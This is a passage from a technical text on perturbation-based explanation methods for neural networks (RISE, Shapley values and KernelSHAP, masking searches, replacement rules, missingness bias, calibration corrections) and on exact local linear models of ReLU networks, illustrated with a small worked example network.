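Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispensed with both the fitting and the superpixels, which they thought might not follow the regions that matter. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that keep it:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(S) \mid i \in S\,] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{n=1}^{N} u(S_n)\, m_n(i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the probability of keeping a pixel, and $m_n(i)$ is 1 if mask $n$ keeps pixel $i$ and 0 otherwise. A pixel scores highly if the network tends to recognise the class when that pixel is visible.

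Masking each pixel independently would allow an enormous number of masks, and such fine patterns might make the network behave erratically. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start with a coarse 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with probability one half. They smoothly enlarge the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, then crop it at a random offset. The resulting masks have soft edges, with values between 0 and 1, and multiplying the image by a mask dims the removed parts to black.

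In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the network ResNet50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest, plausibly, that the training data may have contained few black sheep. RISE needs only a number to average, so they also applied it to an image-captioning model, mapping the parts of a street scene that raised the probability of the words "horse" and "carriage".

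At B, the two masks that keep $x_1$ both give an output of 1, so $x_1$ scores 1, and so does $x_2$. These scores add up to twice the output, so they cannot be shares of it. If there were a third feature that the network ignored, RISE would still give it 0.75, the average output over all masks.

The ranking is still informative. When RISE keeps each feature independently with probability one half, and uses every mask, its score is

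$$a_i = \text{average output over all masks} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{Banzhaf value of } i$$

At B this is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. RISE then ranks features in the same order as an equally weighted linear fit, but its scores start from the average output instead of 0. A RISE score can therefore be compared with others on the same map, but it doesn't measure an amount of evidence. In practice the method samples only some of the masks, which adds noise. Petsiuk and colleagues found that some maps were noisy, especially for images with objects of varying sizes.

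### Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy for redundant evidence was to remove features in every combination. Their method calculates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. To compute them, start with every feature replaced and restore the features one at a time in some order. Credit each feature with the change in the output when it comes back, then average these credits over all possible orders:

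$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. At B there are two orders. If $x_1$ is restored first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ contributes the whole increase. Each feature's average is 0.5, and the two averages add up to the full output of 1.

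Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the same values in a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered every explanation that assigns a fixed amount to each feature's presence and adds these amounts to a starting value, which includes LIME's linear surrogates. They required three properties:

- Local accuracy: the amounts and the starting value add up to the network's output for the actual input.
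- Missingness: a feature absent from the input gets nothing.
- Consistency: if the network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. For example, the surrogate that predicted 1.25 at B violates local accuracy.

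The 2026 taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey calls the adding-up requirement completeness, and compares it with other properties such as symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores) and dummy (a feature that never changes the output gets 0). The methods so far differ on these properties as follows, provided that they use every mask and that LIME does not limit the number of features:

| Method | Adds up to the change in output | Ignored feature gets 0 | Interchangeable features get equal scores |
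| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-at-a-time removal | no | yes | yes |
| Linear fit, equal weights | no | yes | yes |
| RISE | no | no | yes |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes |

Whether this makes Shapley values the best choice depends on how much one cares that the values add up. Banzhaf values have a different property. When two features are merged into one, their total stays the same. For $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ at (1, 1, 1), where any one feature is enough to produce the output, the Banzhaf values are 0.25 each, and merging two of the features gives the pair 0.5. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, but the merged pair gets 0.5 instead of 2/3. This change is awkward for images, because the number of superpixels that cover an object is arbitrary. *Explaining by Removing* argues that Shapley values give the most complete explanation, but grants that which property is better may depend on the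 use.

A more serious problem for readers is that Shapley values do not distinguish between features that can replace each other and features that must both be present. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1), the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5, yet removing either feature lowers the output to 0, whereas at B it changes nothing. The joint effect that Blücher and colleagues report distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 at B and −1 for the minimum. With many features, however, joint effects of pairs are not enough, because an interaction may involve three or more features.

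### Sampling and KernelSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires $2^d$ model outputs, so in practice one estimates them by averaging over random feature orders. At B, a single order gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The average of 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.05, so two runs will usually give slightly different answers.

Lundberg and Lee also introduced KernelSHAP, which obtains all the Shapley values from one linear regression. It is LIME's fit without a limit on the number of features and with these weights:

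$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\, |S|\, (d - |S|)}$$

The weight is largest for masks that keep very few features or nearly all of them. With 15 features, a mask that keeps one has about 1,700 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. The weight is infinite for the masks that keep nothing or everything, so the surrogate has to match the network exactly on those two. Programs impose these matches as constraints instead of using infinite weights.

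At B, the constraints set the intercept to 0 and make the slopes add up to 1. Within these constraints, slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the other two masks best. The equally weighted fit happens to have the same slopes, but it is off by 0.25 on all four masks, while KernelSHAP is exact on two and predicts 0.5 instead of 1 on the others. With three features, the slopes can differ too. For the maximum, they are 0.25 in the equally weighted fit and 1/3 in KernelSHAP.

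Lundberg and Lee report that the regression needs fewer runs of the network to reach similar accuracy than sampling each feature's value separately. They also found in user studies that SHAP agreed better with human intuition, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Searching for one mask

Other methods look for a single informative mask instead of averaging over many. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest part of an image whose removal destroys the class score. Each pixel has a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it completely. Write $x_m$ for the image altered by mask $m$, and $f$ for the score. The search solves

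$$\min_{m} \; \lambda \, \| 1 - m \|_1 + f(x_m)$$

The first term penalizes the total amount removed. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. Their preservation game instead looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high. They solve both by gradient descent, so their method, unlike LIME or RISE, needs the network's gradients.

A search of this kind tends to find patterns that confuse the network instead of evidence that it uses. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole, which would have been the natural answer. The network stopped recognising both images, but neither mask shows how it had recognised them. Replacing pixels with noise or a constant colour made such artefacts more likely than blurring did, because they can create sharp contrasts.

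To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so that the mask cannot depend on an exact alignment. They also search over a coarse 28 × 28 mask, enlarge it, and penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. If $\tau$ is the random shift and $\nabla m$ measures the change from one mask value to the next, the full problem is

$$\min_{m} \; \lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{v} \|\nabla m(v)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau \big[ f(x_m \text{ shifted by } \tau) \big]$$

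In a test on a photograph of a truck, blurring a box chosen from the mask sharply reduced the probability of the class. Blurring a box on the truck's back bumper, which another method's heat map had highlighted, raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850. The test is a fair check that the mask found something the network relies on, but it used only one photograph, and the mask had been optimised for exactly this kind of blurring.

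At B, the objective is 1 if both features are kept, since nothing is removed and the output stays at 1. It is $2\lambda$ if both are removed, since the output falls to 0. No mask does better than both of these, so the best solution is to remove both features if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and neither if it is above. But the output is flat around (1, 1), so if gradient descent starts with everything kept, the network's gradient is zero and the penalty holds the mask there, even when removing both would be better. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this starting point by first blurring a circle in the middle of the image that is large enough to suppress the score by 99%.

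The preservation game has the opposite problem at B, where it has too many solutions. When $\lambda$ is below 1, keeping only $x_1$, keeping only $x_2$, and keeping half of each are equally good.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the penalties in the earlier method are hard to balance. The score, the size of the mask and its smoothness are in different units, so changing $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ gives a different mask with no clear way of comparing the two. They fix the area instead and find the best mask of that size, then look for the smallest area $a$ that reaches a required score $f_0$:

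$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \,:\, \text{area}(m) = a} f(x_m), \qquad a^* = \min \{ a : f(x_{m_a}) \ge f_0 \}$$

They call the result an extremal perturbation. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values and penalise any difference from a list of zeros followed by ones, where the target area sets the number of ones. This also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. To make the mask smooth, they build it from overlapping soft discs and take the highest value at each pixel, because averaging, as ordinary smoothing does, would pull fully kept pixels below 1.

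For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% or so of the image gave a higher "porcupine" score than the whole image, and blurring about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring everything. The rest of the picture may have lowered the score, or the search may have found a mask that happens to suit this network. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Fong and colleagues point out that if a mask is extremal, no smaller mask reaches the required score. This holds only if the search finds the best mask at each size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Fong and colleagues also tried only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. The claim does not cover other masks of the same size. At B, either half of the input is a smallest sufficient set, and a user who sees only one of these solutions may conclude that the other feature does not matter. *Explaining by Removing*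 warns that methods that select a set of features may also pick one member of a correlated group and leave out the rest.

### Six answers about the same input

All the answers at B come from the same four outputs:

| Method | What it measures | Answer at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | Fall in the output from removing this feature alone | (0, 0) |
| Linear fit, equal weights | Slopes of the linear model closest to all four outputs | (0.5, 0.5), intercept 0.25 |
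| RISE | Average output when this feature is kept | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | Average rise from adding this feature, over all orders | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Deletion mask | Smallest removal that brings the output to 0 | remove both |
| Preservation mask, extremal perturbation | Smallest part that keeps the output at 1 | keep either one |

These answers are all valid, but they serve different purposes. Occlusion is suited to testing whether the decision would change if one piece of evidence were removed, Shapley values to dividing the output among the features, and a preservation mask to finding how little evidence is enough.

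The methods mostly agree at A = (0.4, 0.3), which is below the cap. Occlusion, the linear fit and the Shapley values all give (0.4, 0.3), because each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. RISE gives (0.55, 0.5), which ranks the features in the same order. The large disagreements at B therefore come from the interaction between the features.

Real networks have many interactions, and explanations of them disagree a lot. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this kind of disagreement to the methods' different mathematical choices. That fits the table, but with real networks, sampling noise and poor searches can also contribute.

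### Cost in runs of the network

Occlusion needs one run per position of the square, plus one for the original image. The exact forms of the linear fit over all masks, RISE and the Shapley values all need $2^d$ runs, which is about $10^{15}$ for an image with 50 superpixels. Published experiments use far fewer:

| Method | Runs for one explanation | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 442 | 64-pixel square moved in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image |
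| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 | one run per sampled mask |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | for the networks VGG16 and ResNet50 respectively |
| Shapley values by sampling | $d + 1$ per random order | the user chooses the number of orders |
| KernelSHAP | one per sampled mask | the user chooses the number of masks |
| Deletion mask | 300 forward and backward | Fong and Vedaldi's standard setting |
| Extremal perturbation | 9,600 forward and backward | 1,600 steps for each of six areas |

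These figures assume a single replacement for each removed feature. KernelSHAP normally averages over values from other data, so 1,000 masks with 100 such values each would need 100,000 runs. Most of these methods still need far fewer runs than the original prediction-difference analysis, which takes hundreds of thousands per image, but they can still be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the image network Inception. Explaining a prediction of a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) took them less than 3 seconds, using 5,000 samples on a laptop.

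Some models have a structure that makes most of the runs unnecessary. Lundberg and Lee note that if the model is linear and its features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. They also give an algorithm for the maximum of $d$ inputs whose running time grows with $d^2$ rather than $2^d$. A later method, TreeSHAP, avoids exponential running time for decision trees. None of these methods gives exact values for a general deep network.

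Another way to save time is to train a second network to produce the explanations. *Explaining by Removing* describes several such methods. CXPlain learns from removal scores calculated the slow way, and then needs no separate run for each feature of a new input. Others learn to select features or draw masks directly, and by 2021 Jethani and colleagues had a version for Shapley values. These methods move the heavy computation to the training stage, which is worthwhile when there are thousands of predictions to explain. However, the second network can make errors, and finding them for a particular input requires the slow calculation.

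## What should replace an input that has been removed?

A network needs a value for every feature, so a removed value must be replaced with another. Zero is a natural candidate because it adds nothing to the weighted sum of a neuron in the first layer, but it is also an ordinary value, such as black in an image or the freezing point in a column of Celsius temperatures.

The small network $g$ shows how much the choice can matter. Its output at B = (1, 1) is 1. Suppose that removing a feature means setting it to −1, 0 or 0.5:

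| Replacement value | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ | Output without both | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The network and the input are the same in all three rows. Each feature looks indispensable when the replacement value is −1, either one is enough when it is 0, and neither seems to matter when it is 0.5.

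### Six replacement rules

A constant fill, such as black or grey, hides a patch's contents but leaves its outline and adds sharp edges. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and the convolutional network ResNet-50 classified the result, which resembled a grid of black squares, as a crossword puzzle. A constant fill can also change too little. If part of an object is already black, a black fill changes nothing there, so occlusion gives that part a score of 0 however much the network relies on it.

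Blurring removes fine detail but leaves colour and rough shape. A blurred orange is still a round orange blob, so the output of a network that recognises oranges by colour will barely change, and the fruit will seem not to matter. When Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs, they could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. Blur adds less artificial content than a black square does, but one blurred region in a sharp picture is still unnatural.

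Filling the removed region with random noise erases its colour and shape but adds a fine texture full of tiny edges. The network may respond to a patch of static in a clear sky as if it were gravel or cloth. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, suspect that crude fills of this kind activate the edge-detecting filters in a network's early layers.

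Marginal replacement draws the missing value from other examples, regardless of the remaining features. Every value is real and nothing of the original value remains, but the model may then make its prediction from an impossible combination. For a patient with a body mass index (BMI) of 45, for example, the method might draw a waist of 65 cm from someone else's record.

Conditional replacement replaces a removed feature with values that are likely given the remaining features, as Zintgraf's patch sampler does using surrounding pixels. The replacement therefore keeps any information those features carry about the removed one. If a patient's BMI is 45, every likely waist measurement is large, so removing the waist measurement barely changes the prediction. The method also adds the assumptions of the statistical model that supplies the values.

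**Generated fills.** Chang and colleagues filled the removed regions using a neural network trained to complete pictures, a form of conditional replacement for large and irregular regions. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being kept, samples masks from these probabilities, and fills the gaps with the network. It then adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent to find a small set of original pixels that keeps the log-odds of the class high. One image takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

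A generator can make an important region seem unimportant by restoring the evidence that was removed. If a mask covers a duck's head but not its body, a good generator may fill in another duck's head, and the prediction will then barely change even if the classifier relied on the head.

Chang and colleagues compared their generator with five other fills on 1,971 ImageNet photographs. The maps made with the generator had the smallest share of their area outside the box people drew around the object. This test measures plausibility, meaning how well a map matches where people see the object, rather than faithfulness to what the network used.

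In another test, on 1,533 photographs, they replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given amount. FIDO's maps needed the fewest. The generator used to make those maps also filled the gaps in this test, which gave them an advantage. But maps made with a simpler generator, or with the average of nearby pixels, also did better than those made with constants, blur or noise.

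Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts when they searched for pixels to delete than for pixels to keep. They suggest that lowering one class's probability is too easy, because raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes lowers it.

### Marginal or conditional?

The most disputed choice in using Shapley values for tabular data is between marginal and conditional replacement. Suppose two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. A model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), if only $x_2$ is known, marginal replacement draws $x_1$ from all the data, where its average is 0. Conditional replacement draws $x_1$ from cases in which $x_2 = 1$, where its average is 0.8.

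| Features kept | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.6, 0.4)** |

In the conditional column, $x_2$ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.4. It gets this credit because it predicts $x_1$, although the model never uses $x_2$.

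*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) sets out both sides of the dispute. Janzing and colleagues (2019) object to crediting a feature the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) turned this objection into the dummy axiom, under which such a feature must score 0. On the other side, Frye and colleagues (2019) object that marginal replacement evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur.

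A small example shows why impossible points can matter. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same value, 0 or 1, equally often, and a network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 8\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The ReLU term is zero for every row of the data, so training could neither reveal nor correct it. To explain the output of 1 at (1, 1), marginal replacement also evaluates (1, 0), where the output is 9. The Shapley values are then 2.5 and −2, although the output never exceeds 1 on real data. Conditional replacement uses only inputs that occur in the data and gives 0.25 to each feature. The marginal scores describe the function correctly, and a user who expects to encounter (1, 0) would want to know that the output there is 9. For other users, the scores mostly reflect a term that training happened to leave in the function.

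Chen and colleagues argue that whether to draw replacement values from the marginal or the conditional distribution depends on the purpose. Their example for explaining a model is a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley values computed each way, and set the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

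The result was almost guaranteed, though. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly this amount.

Chen and colleagues illustrate learning about the world with a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit across each group. But marginal values also improved when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes. A researcher can therefore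 get much of the benefit of conditional values by choosing a different model.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the user chooses to list. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health records from 25,535 people, without using BMI as an input. When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, it received conditional credit and the other features lost some. They suggest using this to detect bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its designers left out. They acknowledge that an analysis of correlations could also find such stand-ins.

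They think explanations should be true to the model for most uses, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice. This seems right when the question is why a network made a decision, because a score of 0.4 for a feature the network ignores is not faithful to what it computes. Users should still check whether their SHAP values use conditional or marginal averages, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones.

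### The off-distribution objection

The complaint about impossible points applies to most perturbation methods, and as a general argument it has three premises:

1. The altered inputs are unlike the data on which the network was trained.
2. The network's outputs on such inputs are unreliable.
3. The method computes its explanation from those outputs.

If all three premises hold, the explanation is unreliable too. The last is true by construction, since every score combines outputs on altered inputs. The premise about unfamiliar inputs is nearly always true of black squares and noise, and less so of good conditional fills. Most of the disagreement is about whether the outputs are unreliable, and in what sense.

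Hooker and colleagues argued that when accuracy falls after features are removed, one cannot tell whether the network lacked information or was thrown off by a strange input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this common argument too weak. They reply that there is no such distinction to make in a single trained network, because someone only replaced the features and saw the output change.

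One argument is that people assume an explanation reflects what the network learned from data. On unfamiliar inputs, however, the output depends heavily on things the data did not determine, such as the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

Suppose someone trains a network to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a special mask token and comparing the two outputs. The network never saw that token during training, so its output for the token is largely arbitrary.

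The argument is persuasive in this extreme case, but unfamiliar inputs do not always produce arbitrary outputs. Networks often generalise to them, and one can measure how well.

Hase and colleagues compared five rules for replacing tokens (words or pieces of words) removed from text. They trained ten copies each of two language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell under each rule.

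Accuracy fell least with the mask token or with the network's attention to the removed tokens blocked. The better of these two beat the next-best rule by up to 5.5 points. Replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token. Conditional replacement, in which another language model fills the gaps, was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though its sentences should look the most natural. This is probably because the new words also influence the prediction. For example, filling the gap in "the acting was ___" with "superb" can change the review's meaning. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how strange an input is.

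To fix this, they also trained the network on altered inputs, adding to each training batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. The network learns to estimate the label from the remaining tokens, which gives removal a definite meaning. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

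The training also changed which explanations a search could find. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search easily found small sets of words on which ordinary networks were at least as confident as on the full text. On the retrained networks, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15 points. Many of the earlier sets probably looked sufficient because the ordinary networks behaved oddly on fragments. The change was much smaller on the other datasets.

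### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues found that the errors on altered images are systematic, and named the effect missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can remove a patch by dropping its token. This comes much closer to treating the patch as unknown than any fill does.

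They blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S:

- ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread across the classes.
- ResNet-50 changed its prediction quickly even when the least relevant patches went first.
- With a quarter of the image gone, ResNet-50's new predictions had little to do with its original ones. When ViT-S changed its prediction, it usually chose a related class.

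Grey, random colours and noise had much the same effect on ResNet-50 as black, while blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. ViT-S was already much less biased than ResNet-50 when both networks received blacked-out images, and dropping tokens reduced its bias further.

The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches. For any two colours, these patches overlapped hardly more than they would in random rankings. Blacking out LIME's top patches also changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than blacking out random ones. That test uses black patches, so it has the same bias and does not prove that the explanations were wrong.

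Training ResNet-50 with half of the image patches blacked out removed most of the problem. But as with the retrained text networks, the explanations then describe the retrained network, so they are of little use to someone who has to explain the original.

The problem also affects newer networks. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a vision transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but changes its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, has built-in support for blanks in a table, but using them made the bias worse on two of the medical datasets they tested.

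### Correcting the outputs

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, leave the altered inputs as they are and correct the network's outputs on them. They start from calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a two-class network predicts a photograph's class with probability 0.99, and still gives that class 0.99 when half of the patches are masked, although it is right only 70% of the time on photographs masked this heavily. The masked patches then seem to contribute nothing. If the output were calibrated, it would have fallen to 0.70, and the explanation would have shown a loss of 0.29.

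Decker and colleagues make the connection precise for averages over a whole dataset. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in the network's average cross-entropy loss (its usual training error) when it sees the features in $S$ instead of none. Let $f_S$ be its output when it sees only those features, $f_\emptyset$ its output when it sees none, and $Y$ the true label. Then

$$v(S) = D_{KL}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - CE(f_S)$$

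The first term measures how far the network's output is from the true class frequencies when every input is replaced. The middle term is the information that $f_S$ carries about the label, and the last is the calibration error. If the network is calibrated under every mask, only the middle term remains.

They also prove a bound for single explanations, but it is too loose to be useful for Shapley values. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the mean squared difference between the actual explanation and the one from a perfectly calibrated network is at most $2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$, where $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error under any mask. At 95% confidence, the square root alone is about 4.9, but the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1. The case for correcting single explanations therefore depends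 on experiments.

Their correction, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, the one-constant rescaling of logits that Blücher and colleagues also used. In the two-class example, dividing the logits by a temperature of about 5.4 turns 0.99 into 0.70. ReCalX uses a different temperature for each level of masking:

1. Divide the possible shares of masked features into equal bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
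2. For each bin, mask validation examples at random to that extent. Decker and colleagues used 200 examples with ten masks each.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on these altered examples, using their true labels.
4. When computing an explanation, divide the logits for each altered input by the temperature of its bin.

Decker and colleagues measured calibration on at least 5,000 new examples per dataset. For ImageNet networks with masked pixels set to zero, the largest calibration errors across masking levels were:

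| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted to unmasked images | ReCalX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made the vision transformer's calibration worse on masked images, so good calibration on whole images does not carry over to masked ones. With blur, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 80% to 97%. For two kinds of network on four tabular datasets, the reduction ranged from 7% to 92%.

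The gains for the explanations were smaller. With ReCalX, explanations by LIME, KernelSHAP and one-at-a-time removal changed 3% to 23% less on average under tiny changes to the input. Decker and colleagues also ranked the features of each tabular dataset by averaging Shapley values over many examples, then removed the top features and retrained. On electricity price data, removing the top three raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and 24% with the original one.

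The group's earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared Shapley maps with records of where people look for evidence. The rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 for the vision transformer, with smaller gains for LIME. These figures measure plausibility, so they provide little evidence about whether the maps became more faithful.

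ReCalX never changes the network's top predicted class for an altered image. This keeps the corrected network close to the original, but if the original classifies a masked image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, the corrected network does too, only with a different confidence.

Sridhar and colleagues address this shift between classes with MCal, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. They choose the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match the network's predictions on the originals as closely as possible. The fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent will not get stuck in a poor solution. With 1,000 classes, however, there are about a million numbers to fit, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting.

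On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias as much as retraining the whole network, or more. The bias measure only compares how often the network predicts each class with and without masking, so a network that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. But the reported accuracy also held up or improved at every level of masking, which random guessing would not achieve.

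## How can a piecewise-linear network be written out exactly?

Anyone who has the weights of a network made of ReLU or other piecewise-linear neurons can calculate exactly the linear function that the network applies around a given input. This function can serve as an explanation of the prediction. It removes no features, so it needs no rule for replacing them.

Piecewise-linear networks use activation functions made of straight pieces. ReLU has two pieces, one of them flat. Leaky ReLU gives the flat piece a gentle slope, and a maxout neuron computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats all three together because a network that uses any of them divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one.

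### From an activation pattern to weights and a bias

Take a network with two hidden layers, activation function $f$, weight matrices $W_l$ and bias vectors $b_l$:

$$z_1 = W_1 x + b_1, \qquad z_2 = W_2 f(z_1) + b_2, \qquad \text{logits} = W_3 f(z_2) + b_3$$

Without $f$, the logits would be a linear function of $x$. The derivation replaces $f$ with the straight piece that each neuron is currently using:

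1. Run the network on the input and record which piece each hidden neuron is on. This record is the activation pattern.
2. Write each neuron's activation as $f(z) = rz + t$, where $r$ is the slope of its piece and $t$ the intercept. A ReLU neuron has $r = 1$ if it is on and $r = 0$ if it is off, and $t = 0$ either way.
3. Put the slopes of layer $l$ on the diagonal of a matrix $R_l$ and the intercepts in a vector $t_l$, so that $f(z_l) = R_l z_l + t_l$.
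4. Substitute each layer into the next and collect the terms that multiply $x$.

The result is $\text{logits} = Wx + b$, with

$$W = W_3 R_2 W_2 R_1 W_1, \qquad b = W_3\big(R_2\,(W_2(R_1 b_1 + t_1) + b_2) + t_2\big) + b_3$$

This is the local linear model. In a ReLU network, each $R_l$ contains only ones and zeros, so multiplying by it sets the outputs of inactive neurons to zero. Extra layers add more factors. The bias $b$ is what the network would output for an all-zero input if every neuron stayed on its current piece.

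*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula for activations with any number of pieces. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the ReLU version and applies it to both regression and classification. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the same representation to derive attributions for deep ReLU networks.

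One can also calculate $W$ by summing over paths through the network. A path runs from one feature, through one neuron in every hidden layer, to one logit. In a ReLU network, each path whose neurons are all on contributes the product of the weights along it, and a feature's weight for a logit is the sum of these products over the paths between them. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds its explanations from these separate terms, and *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes its local linear models in the same way. A network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 neurons has about 3.3 million paths from each pixel to each logit, but matrix multiplication gives the total without listing them.

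The small network $g$ has only one hidden layer. In matrix form,

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = 0$$

At A = (0.4, 0.3), the neuron with bias 0 receives 0.7 and is on. The neuron with bias −1 receives −0.3 and is off. The diagonal of $R_1$ is therefore (1, 0), and

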